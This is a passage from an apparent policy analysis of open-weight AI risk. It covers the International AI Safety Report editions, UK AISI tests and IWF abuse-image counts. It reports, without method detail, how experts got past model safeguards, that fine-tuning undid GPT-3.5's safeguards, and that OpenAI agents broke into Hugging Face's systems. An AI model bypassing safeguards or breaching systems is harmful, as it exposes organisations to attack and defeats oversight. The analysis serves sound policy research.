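Vallance also said that the AI Safety Institute had gained privileged access to models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, sometimes before release. The institute needed these companies' cooperation to examine their closed models properly, whereas it could download open-weight models without permission. Its close relations with these companies were therefore partly a practical necessity, but they also gave the companies more regular contact with officials than their open competitors were likely to have, whether or not anyone intended this.

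### The promised frontier AI bill

The new government had promised legislation since the summer of 2024, when Kyle said it would be "highly targeted". In early November he said it would arrive the following year. Lord Ranger, a Conservative peer, complained in the debate that these announcements were like a "trail of breadcrumbs" for companies trying to work out what was coming.

The voluntary system was still in place in mid-2025. UK Parliament's *Google* (2025) is a written answer of 7 July to a question about whether Google had kept the safety commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. In it, the minister Feryal Clark said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that the renamed AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers. The institute was still part of DSIT.

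In December, UK Parliament published another answer under the same heading, about a partnership between DSIT and Google DeepMind. Answering for the government, Baroness Lloyd described a non-binding memorandum to support its plan for using AI. The question had mentioned an automated science laboratory and the use of the company's models in public services. The memorandum strengthens the case for the safeguards Stowell had requested, because DSIT would now be regulating a partner whose help it wanted. It is not evidence of capture, since a government can buy or borrow a company's technology and still regulate the company firmly.

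Britain still had no frontier AI bill by the autumn of 2026. The government's AI update of 7 September listed none, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill and a single AI regulator. Britain had therefore adopted neither the rules protecting large closed developers that the Lords committee had feared nor the mandatory safety tests it had proposed.

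Large companies may have had influence even though there was no law, since some of them may have preferred voluntary commitments. Without a law, ministers had not yet had to legally define a low-risk open model.

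## Scientific synthesis: open-weight models in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, has had three editions and two shorter updates since the Bletchley summit. They summarise research and make no policy recommendations, including on whether developers should publish weights. The three editions reviewed the same four harms over 21 months, which makes the series the fullest official record of how the evidence changed.

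### How the team works

Each edition has writers, senior advisers and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments. The panel helps set the scope and comments on the draft, but the independent experts writing the report have full discretion over its content. The interim report, which the UK government published in May 2024, had 75 contributors. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, had 96, and the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues had more than 100.

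Some panel members had already taken part in the British assessments. Angela McLean, who told the Lords committee how worried she was about disinformation, represented the United Kingdom on the interim report's panel. Yi Zeng, who chaired the Bletchley roundtable that warned most clearly about open models, represents China.

The team relies on published research, some of it too new for peer review, and has its own criteria for quality. For example, a source should describe its methods and their limits, discuss possible objections in good faith, and have influenced other scientists. The influence criterion probably favours well-known laboratories. In the references, an asterisk marks work published by AI companies and preprints with at least half their authors from such companies. The asterisks are worth checking in the biology section, where companies produced much of the evidence.

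Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to comment on the 2025 edition. The fourteen firms that reviewed it included Meta, Hugging Face and Zhipu (now Z.AI), which support or publish open weights, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which keep their leading models closed. The writers also held differing views. Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 paper favoured holding back some highly capable models, and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who had argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, both joined for the full report. The 19 civil-society reviewers included the Mozilla Foundation but no child-protection charity.

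Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated panel members for the first full report. For 2026 the number of countries fell to 29, and the missing one is probably the United States. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on both earlier panels, but Bengio and colleagues do not list him as a contributor for 2026, whereas 23 countries, including China and the United Kingdom, kept the same representative. If so, the panel no longer includes the country with most of the leading closed developers, though it still includes China, which leads in open weights.

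Governments nominated advisers but did not endorse the findings, and the 2024 and 2025 reports both state that they do not represent the views of any government.

### Openness in each edition

In May 2024 the interim International AI Safety Report discussed open release, using the term "open-source", in one paragraph about "cross-cutting" technical risk factors, much as the UK government had done in *Frontier AI* seven months earlier. The concern was that software spreads so quickly that a fault or dangerous ability can do harm worldwide before anyone reacts. This applies to closed models as well. ChatGPT, which is closed, had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch. However, a developer can withdraw a closed model, which nobody can do with an open model after its release.

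The International AI Safety Report sets two benefits against this. More people, with more varied backgrounds, can look for faults in an open model and help to fix them. Because people customise open models, some versions may also lack a fault that others have. The report adds that neither benefit stops someone who intends to do harm. The passage names no particular harm and states that it does not assess the overall impact of open models.

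The International AI Safety Report connected openness with only one of the four harms in its chapter on misuse. According to the biology section, narrow biological tools, which can redesign proteins, are often widely available, so meaningful safeguards are hard to apply. The UK government had made nearly the same point about design tools in *Frontier AI*.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 switched to the term "open-weight" and gave the subject its own section. Its executive summary now listed the benefits before the risks. According to the summary, open weights help research and innovation, including AI safety research, and make models more transparent and their flaws easier to detect. The risk was malicious or misguided use that a developer would find difficult or impossible to monitor or mitigate. Again, the summary did not link this risk to any particular harm.

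The report was slightly more specific in its sections on hacking and biology. The hacking section mentioned that publishing weights brings significant benefits and risks of misuse, and referred readers to the section on openness. The biology section described a continuing debate about releasing open-weight models, "particularly AI tools for creating biological and chemical structures", so the emphasis was still on design tools. The report also kept most of the earlier paragraph about irreversible release, but left out the argument that customised versions may avoid a shared fault.

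Writing for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, almost eight weeks before publication. In that time OpenAI announced its o3 model and DeepSeek released R1, so Bengio added a note about both. He cited R1 as evidence that researchers were making advanced reasoning cheaper, but did not mention that anyone could download it. The omission is notable because a cheap reasoning model with open weights is more relevant to the section on openness than almost any evidence available in December.

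Bengio later concluded that the field was moving too fast for one publication a year, so his team began to issue Key Updates between editions. The UK government published the first in October 2025. Bengio wrote in its foreword that models could now reason step by step and work on their own for longer, which created new challenges for biological risk, cyber-security and the oversight of AI systems, but he did not mention open weights.

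The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* returned to the subject of openness in November 2025. It was the second of two updates between editions, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). The update highlighted that open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and suggested that this was changing the risks. The UK's AI Security Institute has since put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, Semafor reported.

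The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concentrated on how open weights affect safeguards. It found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the Canadian research institute IISD. *AI Safety Report 2026*, from the German technology site heise online, similarly reported that people can still get around the safeguards of AI models and that open-weight models are particularly vulnerable. Both findings are about the developer's loss of control and apply to misuse in general, so they do not show which harm grows most when that control is gone.

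### Marginal risk as a test

The International AI Safety Report has used the concept of marginal risk since its interim version. The interim report said that the danger of deliberate misuse depends on what an open model adds beyond the closed models people can already use and other technologies such as internet search. The 2025 report's paragraph on irreversible release makes a looser comparison, saying that an open model "could be a concern" if it adds risk compared with the alternatives and giving internet search as the only example.

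In 2024 and early 2025, the team cited biology comparisons between a model and either the internet or human experts, but none between an open model and a closed one.

The evidence on safeguards is closer to what an assessment of marginal risk requires. In November 2025 the team reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each succeeds about 7% of the time, and an attacker would need about 43 of them for a 95% chance of success, while someone running a model without safeguards needs only one. On these figures, openness saves a determined attacker perhaps an afternoon's work, unless the company running the closed model notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

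This calculation is rough. The figure appears just after a sentence about prompt injection, so it may not apply to a user trying to talk a chatbot into helping with a crime.

Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards of a closed model. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's servers but could not download. Such weaknesses in closed models lower the marginal risk of releasing model weights.

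The irreversibility of releasing model weights is harder to offset. The International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but those that wait for better evidence may act too late. The report applied this to AI as a whole, but the dilemma is worse for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them once the evidence arrives.

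### The general findings on the four harms

Bengio's office, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, announced the current edition in the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The table compares its highlights with the team's earlier findings. All of these findings concern what AI adds to a harm, regardless of how developers release the AI.

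| Harm | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | Growing evidence of lower barriers; practical value to novices uncertain | Company tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices |
| Cyber-attacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Significant advances, but still behind human experts | Criminals actively use AI in attacks |
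| Sexual abuse material | A possible use of deepfake tools | A well-established harm without reliable statistics | Non-consensual intimate imagery increasingly common; children not mentioned |
| Manipulation | Persuasive in experiments; overall impact not well understood | Limited evidence on how common or effective it is | No highlight on political manipulation |

### Biological weapons

The report's position on biology changed a great deal in less than a year. The May 2024 version described two ways AI could "speculatively" help an attacker. A model might give people knowledge and expertise they lacked, or it might raise the limit of what experts could make. Few studies had compared chatbots with the internet as a source of dangerous knowledge, and their results were mixed. The report cited two, one from an AI company. Nobody had tested whether a model helped people with practical laboratory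 work.

They also reasonably doubted that statistical significance was a good measure of danger. An experiment with a few dozen volunteers can easily miss a small increase in ability, and a small increase could matter a lot if it led to an epidemic.

Most of the new evidence on language models in the 2025 edition came from OpenAI's own tests. Its o1 model correctly answered 80% of questions about releasing a biological weapon, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, which was four months older. In other experiments, a model's plans for producing such weapons were sometimes better than those of experts who could use the internet. OpenAI raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". Among specialised systems, the best accuracy at predicting how proteins bind to small molecules, which include medicines and chemical weapons, rose from 42% to 90% during 2024.

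These results concern answers, plans and predictions. The International AI Safety Report still considered the need for expertise and resources a barrier. It said the risk could not be assessed comprehensively because governments classify much of the relevant research and safety rules often prohibit the most informative tests.

By February 2026, several companies had released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the report's chair on an AI news site, described the heightened threat of new biological weapons as one of the report's main points. The standard of proof had changed along with the evidence, since the team had emphasised in 2024 that nobody had shown that models helped attackers, but in 2026 drew attention to companies that had taken precautions because they could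 not rule out such help. Both statements could apply to the same model if the tests were too weak to show whether it helped attackers.

This evidence bears only indirectly on open weights, since o1 and the best-known models with strengthened safeguards were all closed. But better safeguards on closed models increase the marginal risk of open ones, because attackers who are reliably refused by a closed model have more to gain from an equally capable model that won't refuse. If open models are less than a year behind, then by the end of 2026 some could have reached the abilities that worried companies in 2025. The lag may be longer in biology, particularly if open developers leave hazardous material out of their training data.

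Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse. This figure does not measure uplift, or how much the tools would help someone cause harm, since a tool that speeds up a trained virologist's work may be useless to anyone else. It also does not show how many of the risky tools are open.

### Cyber-attacks

In the interim report, the best evidence on hacking came from simple exercises. Models could break into a highly insecure website on their own but failed at tasks that required planning over many steps.

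The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 included much better results. In tests on the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by US government research agencies, o1 found 79% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-4o found 21%. Google's Big Sleep system discovered a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and developers fixed it. Hackers working for governments were already using AI to translate technical papers, study known vulnerabilities and debug their code.

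According to the International AI Safety Report, no published system had broken into a real network by itself. On one set of practice problems, models without guidance solved nothing that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. The report also warned that test scores could overstate or understate a model's ability. A score may be too high because the model saw the problems during training. It may be too low because the model narrowly failed at something that a moderately skilled person could easily finish, and the score doesn't reflect how close the model came.

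The team thought attackers would gain an overall advantage if AI automated their work but not the corresponding defences, or if they had advanced AI that some defenders lacked. Open weights give attackers a tool that nobody can take away, but they also give that tool to defenders who cannot afford commercial security products, such as small hospitals.

The hospital would still need people to run it and time to test repairs. After programmers fixed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in common encryption software, many systems stayed exposed for weeks because administrators were slow to install the fix, a delay that a free AI model would have done little to shorten.

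By 2026 the International AI Safety Report was reporting that criminals were using AI. Underground markets sold ready-made AI tools that let less skilled people carry out attacks. An AI agent had also placed in the top 5% of teams in a major competition. The report's highlights do not identify the models behind the criminal tools, so they do not show whether open weights made the trade possible.

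Bengio's own example was a closed model. He told Transformer that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had been used in cyber-attacks in late 2025, allegedly by a group working for the Chinese state. He thought AI's usefulness to hackers had grown much faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them. The case is good evidence that closed release does not prevent serious misuse, but weaker evidence against closed models, since Anthropic could at least see the requests and cut off the users.

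### Sexual abuse imagery

The *International AI Safety Report* could cover this harm because it treated image generation as part of general-purpose AI, whereas the UK government's *Frontier AI* had left image generators out. The interim report of May 2024 had only one sentence on the harm, which said that fake pornography made with AI "may include" child sexual abuse material.

Eight months later, the International AI Safety Report expressed much more certainty that the harm was real. It listed child sexual abuse material among the well-established harms, together with scams, privacy violations and non-consensual intimate images of adults, and added that no combination of techniques could fully solve these problems. Incident reports were common, but there were still no reliable statistics on how often people used AI in this way.

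The 2026 highlights of the International AI Safety Report cite a study that found that 19 out of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in the simulated undressing of women. This figure shows whom the apps target, but not how many images people made with them or how many of the victims were children.

The 2025 executive summary covers abuse material under fake content and open weights in a separate paragraph. It does not connect the two, although Ian Hogarth had done so before the Lords committee in 2023. Someone who read only the summary could reasonably think that openness mattered more for hacking and biology than for abuse material, because the debate about frontier models usually emphasises those harms.

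Nudify apps complicate the comparison with closed models because they are also hosted services, with operators who could refuse requests but make money from accepting them. Some of these apps probably run on open image generators. In those cases, open weights help the operator most, and users never need to download a model.

### Manipulation

The interim report covers disinformation in more detail than abuse imagery, and it distinguishes persuasion from political effect. It cites a study in which AI systems were as persuasive as people in a debate. In another study, a three-exchange conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 15 to 20%, and the change lasted up to two months. The AI was arguing against false beliefs, but the report infers that the same ability could be used to deceive people.

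The International AI Safety Report also gave reasons to doubt that AI would make disinformation much more effective. There was little evidence that personalised messages were more persuasive than other AI-written ones. Crudely edited videos might do as much damage as sophisticated fakes. Some experts thought the difficult part of a disinformation campaign was reaching a large audience, not producing the content. If they were right, cheaper content would make little difference to what voters believed.

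The January 2025 International AI Safety Report said much the same, and still found limited evidence on how common or effective such efforts were. The 2026 edition also covers political manipulation, but none of the six highlights in its press release is about it. According to heise online, the 2026 edition raises a separate concern that people who depend on AI tools may think less critically and trust the results too readily. This can happen without anyone trying to deceive them.

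Open weights probably add less to manipulation than to the other harms, because downloading a model does not give a propagandist an audience. The main advantage is that the user can leave out watermarks, but the team had already found in 2024 that moderately skilled people could remove them from any system's output. Watermarks mostly deter people with little skill, who are also the least likely to run their own model.

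### Criticism of tone and method

The interim report records one dissent, from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative on the panel. He thought the report's tone was "excessively negative" and could leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on regulation and called the lack of attention to human-rights assessments a significant omission.

Bengio wrote in the same publication that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him. The team later moved some way towards Seoighe's view. Near the start of the 2025 edition, it acknowledged that most uses of AI help people and organisations, and it began its summary of open weights with their benefits. But it kept its focus on risks and technical methods.

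*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first full report for dealing mainly with technical ways of reducing risk. The paper starts from system safety, an engineering tradition that studies how people, organisations and machines cause accidents together. It credits the report with exposing fundamental problems in current approaches to AI safety. It also distinguishes reliability from safety, because a model that does exactly what its developer intended can still be part of an arrangement that hurts people.

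This objection is particularly relevant to open-weight models, because technical safeguards are weakest once anyone can download a model, and protection then depends more on other measures. For example, companies that sell DNA can screen orders, police can investigate people who make abuse images, and websites can remove those images. A report that concentrates on technical safeguards will therefore tend to make open models look harder to manage than they are.

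The interim report partly anticipated this criticism, describing political, legal and social measures as equally important but outside its scope. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, covers more of these measures. According to IISD, it discusses society's resilience to harm, including stronger infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats. IISD's headline described the report as recommending solutions, but the Australian government's page on it describes it as making no specific policy recommendations. Both descriptions are understandable, because explaining what resilience would require comes close to recommending it.

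Bengio also had criticisms. After the interim report, he wanted the next edition to explain more clearly how convincing each study was, given its methods. In response, the 2025 edition described gaps in the evidence, including, in its cyber section, the shortage of tests on realistic attacks. In 2026 Bengio told Transformer that the use of AI to create or preserve monopolies got too little attention. The Lords committee had also been worried about market power.

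### Where the team declines to rank

Readers can use the successive editions to check whether a claim has support from more than one laboratory and whether experts still dispute it. But a synthesis cannot fill gaps in the research, such as when nobody has compared an open model with a closed one for a particular crime. The available studies also cover some risks better than others. AI companies have paid for many tests of hacking and biology, while testing how well a model produces child abuse images would usually be illegal.

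The team defined risk in 2024 as a combination of a harm's probability and severity, but did not score the four harms on either. The first two reports discussed fake content first, then manipulation, hacking and biological weapons. The team described the evidence on misuse as ranging from well-documented harms, such as scams, to harms that some experts thought might occur in the coming years. The order of the harms fits that description better than it fits a ranking by severity, which would have put biological weapons at or near the top.

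The International AI Safety Report does not quantify AI risk because it considers the available methods too immature. It also suggests that some harms, including misinformation, may never suit such methods. It contrasts AI with nuclear power, where some regulators require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Engineers can attempt such an estimate because they understand how the parts of a reactor fail, whereas AI developers, according to the report, understand little about how their models work inside.

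The 2024 and 2025 reports also did not cover the benefits of AI, apart from brief acknowledgements. Even with a reliable estimate of how much open weights add to each harm, the reports could not have weighed that added harm against the benefits of open weights for research, security and competition, and they left that decision to governments.

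## Tests and records of harm since 2023

Researchers have now tested several of the dangers that the 2023 papers could only describe. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on the institute's tests of more than 30 advanced systems. Other teams have run controlled trials, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has been counting AI-generated abuse images since early 2023. Figures for different harms are not directly comparable, because tests measure what a model or its user can do under set conditions, while counts include only the harm that somebody found.

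### Biology at the computer and in the laboratory

When the UK government wrote *Frontier AI* in 2023, studies had not shown whether chatbots helped novices in biology more than a web search did. Several later studies made this comparison and found large gains when novices worked at a computer and much smaller ones, if any, in a laboratory.

By late 2025, models were outscoring specialists in written tests. On AISI's biology questions, which cover laboratory techniques and experimental design, people with relevant PhDs scored 38% and the best models scored up to about 61%. The models' lead was even larger in advice on experiments that had gone wrong.

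AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. This does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate among model users would have been about 54%.

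*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gain on computer-based tasks. Novices with language models were "4.16× more accurate" than those without. This figure also appears to be an odds ratio, because average accuracy rose only a little more than threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On one set of long virology questions, the two groups scored about the same.

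*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

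The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial, and estimated that a language model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely).

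Too few people finished for the trial to settle the question. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a dramatic effect of the 2025 models, but the trial could have missed a moderate one.

In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% and 27%, overestimating the model group's success about fivefold. Their error is a reason for caution about any assessment that relies on expert consultation about biological risk, as the UK government's partly did in 2023.

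Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because video shows manual technique better than text does. Over the eight weeks, people in the model group became less convinced that the models were helping them.

AISI reported more practical help from language models. It said novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it has not published the design of these studies, and people who use a model more may also be more persistent in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

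Neither result shows how much open weights add to the risk. The laboratory trial used only closed models, but with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers) switched off. It gives some idea of what a novice might gain from an equally capable open-weight model without such filters. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it did not test the supply-chain obstacle the government had relied on in Annex B.

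The models in the trial are also old by now. Participants received the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in August 2025. People can probably now download a model about as capable overall as those in the trial, though the best closed models are well ahead of it. On the general index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly above GPT-5's 150. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the index does not specifically measure biology.

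### Safeguards for biology first

Closed models' safeguards have improved most in biology. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a way past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one past the second's. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

The same tests show why openness may affect some harms more than others. The table lists how long experts took to find a reliable way past the safeguards in three cases.

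| System and type of request | Expert time |
|---|---|
| Well-defended closed model, biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Same closed model, other misuse | 10 minutes |
| Open-weight model | 20 minutes |

If these cases are typical, using an open-weight model would save an attacker several hours on biological misuse. It would save little or no time on other kinds of misuse, because the closed model's safeguards were weak there. The difference in safeguards would then add to the marginal risk of open release mainly in biology, where closed developers have put in the most work.

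However, AISI did not name the models, and it expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did. The times also do not reflect the other advantages of a downloaded model, such as being able to use it privately and train it further.

Some researchers have looked for safeguards that would survive the release of a model's weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is about filtering the text used to train an open-weight model so that the model never learns certain hazardous biology. AISI described it as early evidence that developers can remove harmful abilities while keeping benign ones, but thought it unclear how precise or effective the method would be in practice.

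Filtering suits biology because the most dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised. It would be much harder to filter out the ability to write a phishing message, which uses the same skills as ordinary business correspondence. Filtering also does not affect models that people have already downloaded. The paper and the stronger biological safeguards on closed models together suggest that developers and researchers treated biology as a priority, though one paper does not show where a whole field has put its effort. The government, by contrast, had listed weapon instruction last among its significant risks in Annex B.

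### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026 AISI released its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI concluded that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

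AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 on this test, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

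AISI warned against inferring other abilities from these results. A model can be good at programming and still know little virology, particularly if its developer has filtered the training data. The estimate therefore does not show that open models are four to seven months behind in biology, persuasion or image generation.

Other measurements of the gap differ somewhat, as the table shows.

| Measurement | Published | Lag of open models |
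|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| AISI, from a general index by Artificial Analysis | December 2025 | About 4 months |
| AISI, from METR's tests of long tasks | December 2025 | Up to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general estimates of the gap are at or below the lower end of the range for hacking. In May 2026 it estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January, or eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate hacking figure for the newer GLM-5.3. This lag is longer than AISI's lower figure, but the two organisations use different tests, so it does not show that the gap grew between July and October.

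General indexes may also overstate the abilities of open models. AISI suggested that developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily to well-known tests, or that open models may be worse at long tasks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it notes that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse.

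When frontier models are improving quickly, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as those the leader can handle.

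The newest closed models had pulled further ahead by then. AISI said that two models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. Soon afterwards, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

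Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once given access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure there was a route through it. A real company with a competent security team would be a harder target, but many small organisations have no such team.

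Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts would help if failures were mostly due to chance, but not if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

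All these results measure what models can do, not harm they have caused. Epoch AI studied something closer to a real threat and found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. This was research and does not show that criminals have done the same.

Defenders have used open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI, a closed developer, broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, a critic, Papadatos, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He may well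 be right about hospitals, but they would not necessarily be safer if only closed models were available.

### Counts of abuse imagery

The best public evidence on synthetic child sexual abuse material is a record of actual harm. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity, found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026).

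The growth rate depends heavily on what is counted. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports that videos rose by more than 26,000%, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. Reports from the public and others that contained realistic AI material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). If the IWF counted images and videos the same way in both years, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, since videos made up over 40% of the 2025 total and almost none of the 2024 total.

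Any fall in still images was short-lived. The IWF later reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a headline that appears alongside the charity's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Such swings are a reason not to read too much into one year's figure, because a single large collection can change the total.

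Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other abuse videos (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*). Some AI videos show real, recognisable children, so synthetic material can still have victims.

The true number is probably much higher than any of these counts. Analysts see only the material they find or others report, so they may never see images kept on a private computer. AI images have also become harder to recognise. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, analysts used to look for an overly polished appearance, but in 2025 this no longer worked reliably. Some AI images may therefore have been counted as ordinary photographs. However, part of the recorded increase could come from more searching or greater public awareness, in which case the actual growth was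 slower than it looks.

In the first half of 2026, under-18s made 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that the makers did not necessarily use AI, since ordinary image editing can also produce fakes.

The counts don't record which tools made the images, so they are weak evidence of how much open image models contribute. The evidence the Lords committee gathered in 2023 gives good reason to think open models do contribute, but in 2025 the charity also found AI abuse material on hosted companion sites and in adverts on mainstream social media. Nobody can work out from the published totals how many images would not exist if developers had kept their image models closed.

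The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. This would cover a person who fine-tunes an ordinary image generator for that purpose and passes the result on, whether or not the original model was open. It would not criminalise publishing a general-purpose image model that someone else later adapts. Police can enforce the offence only if they can find the person who adapted the model or the tool itself, which is difficult when all the work happens offline.

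The IWF reports that in a poll it commissioned, 82% of British adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The poll does not show whether this is possible for models that users can alter.

### Elections and persuasion

There is less evidence on disinformation, and most of it concerns influence on individuals rather than election results. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to research election topics in the week before the vote, or about 13% of eligible voters.

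In a related experiment, people researched political questions with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by almost the same amount. AISI described its findings as early and noted that other research had found deceptive AI explanations could strengthen false beliefs.

This is some reassurance about ordinary use of chatbots, but it leaves the main fear of 2023 largely untested. People in the experiment sought information from systems that nobody had set up to deceive them, whereas a disinformation campaign would send false material to people who had not asked for it. The study also does not show whether fake images or voices changed any votes, and a result from one British election may not hold for a closer contest or a country with less trusted media.

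AISI also tested how well chatbots could change people's political views. Larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones, but additional training for persuasion had a greater effect than size, and it could make small open models about as persuasive as larger, more expensive ones. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

This result makes openness more relevant to disinformation, because a campaigner with access to a cheap model's weights can train it specifically to persuade, without needing the most capable model. In the experiments, though, extra training had a modest effect, increasing the average shift in opinion by about three percentage points among people who had agreed to have the conversation.

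### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

The table compares the main forecasts with later evidence. Most of them come from Annex B, whose 18-month horizon ended around April 2025.

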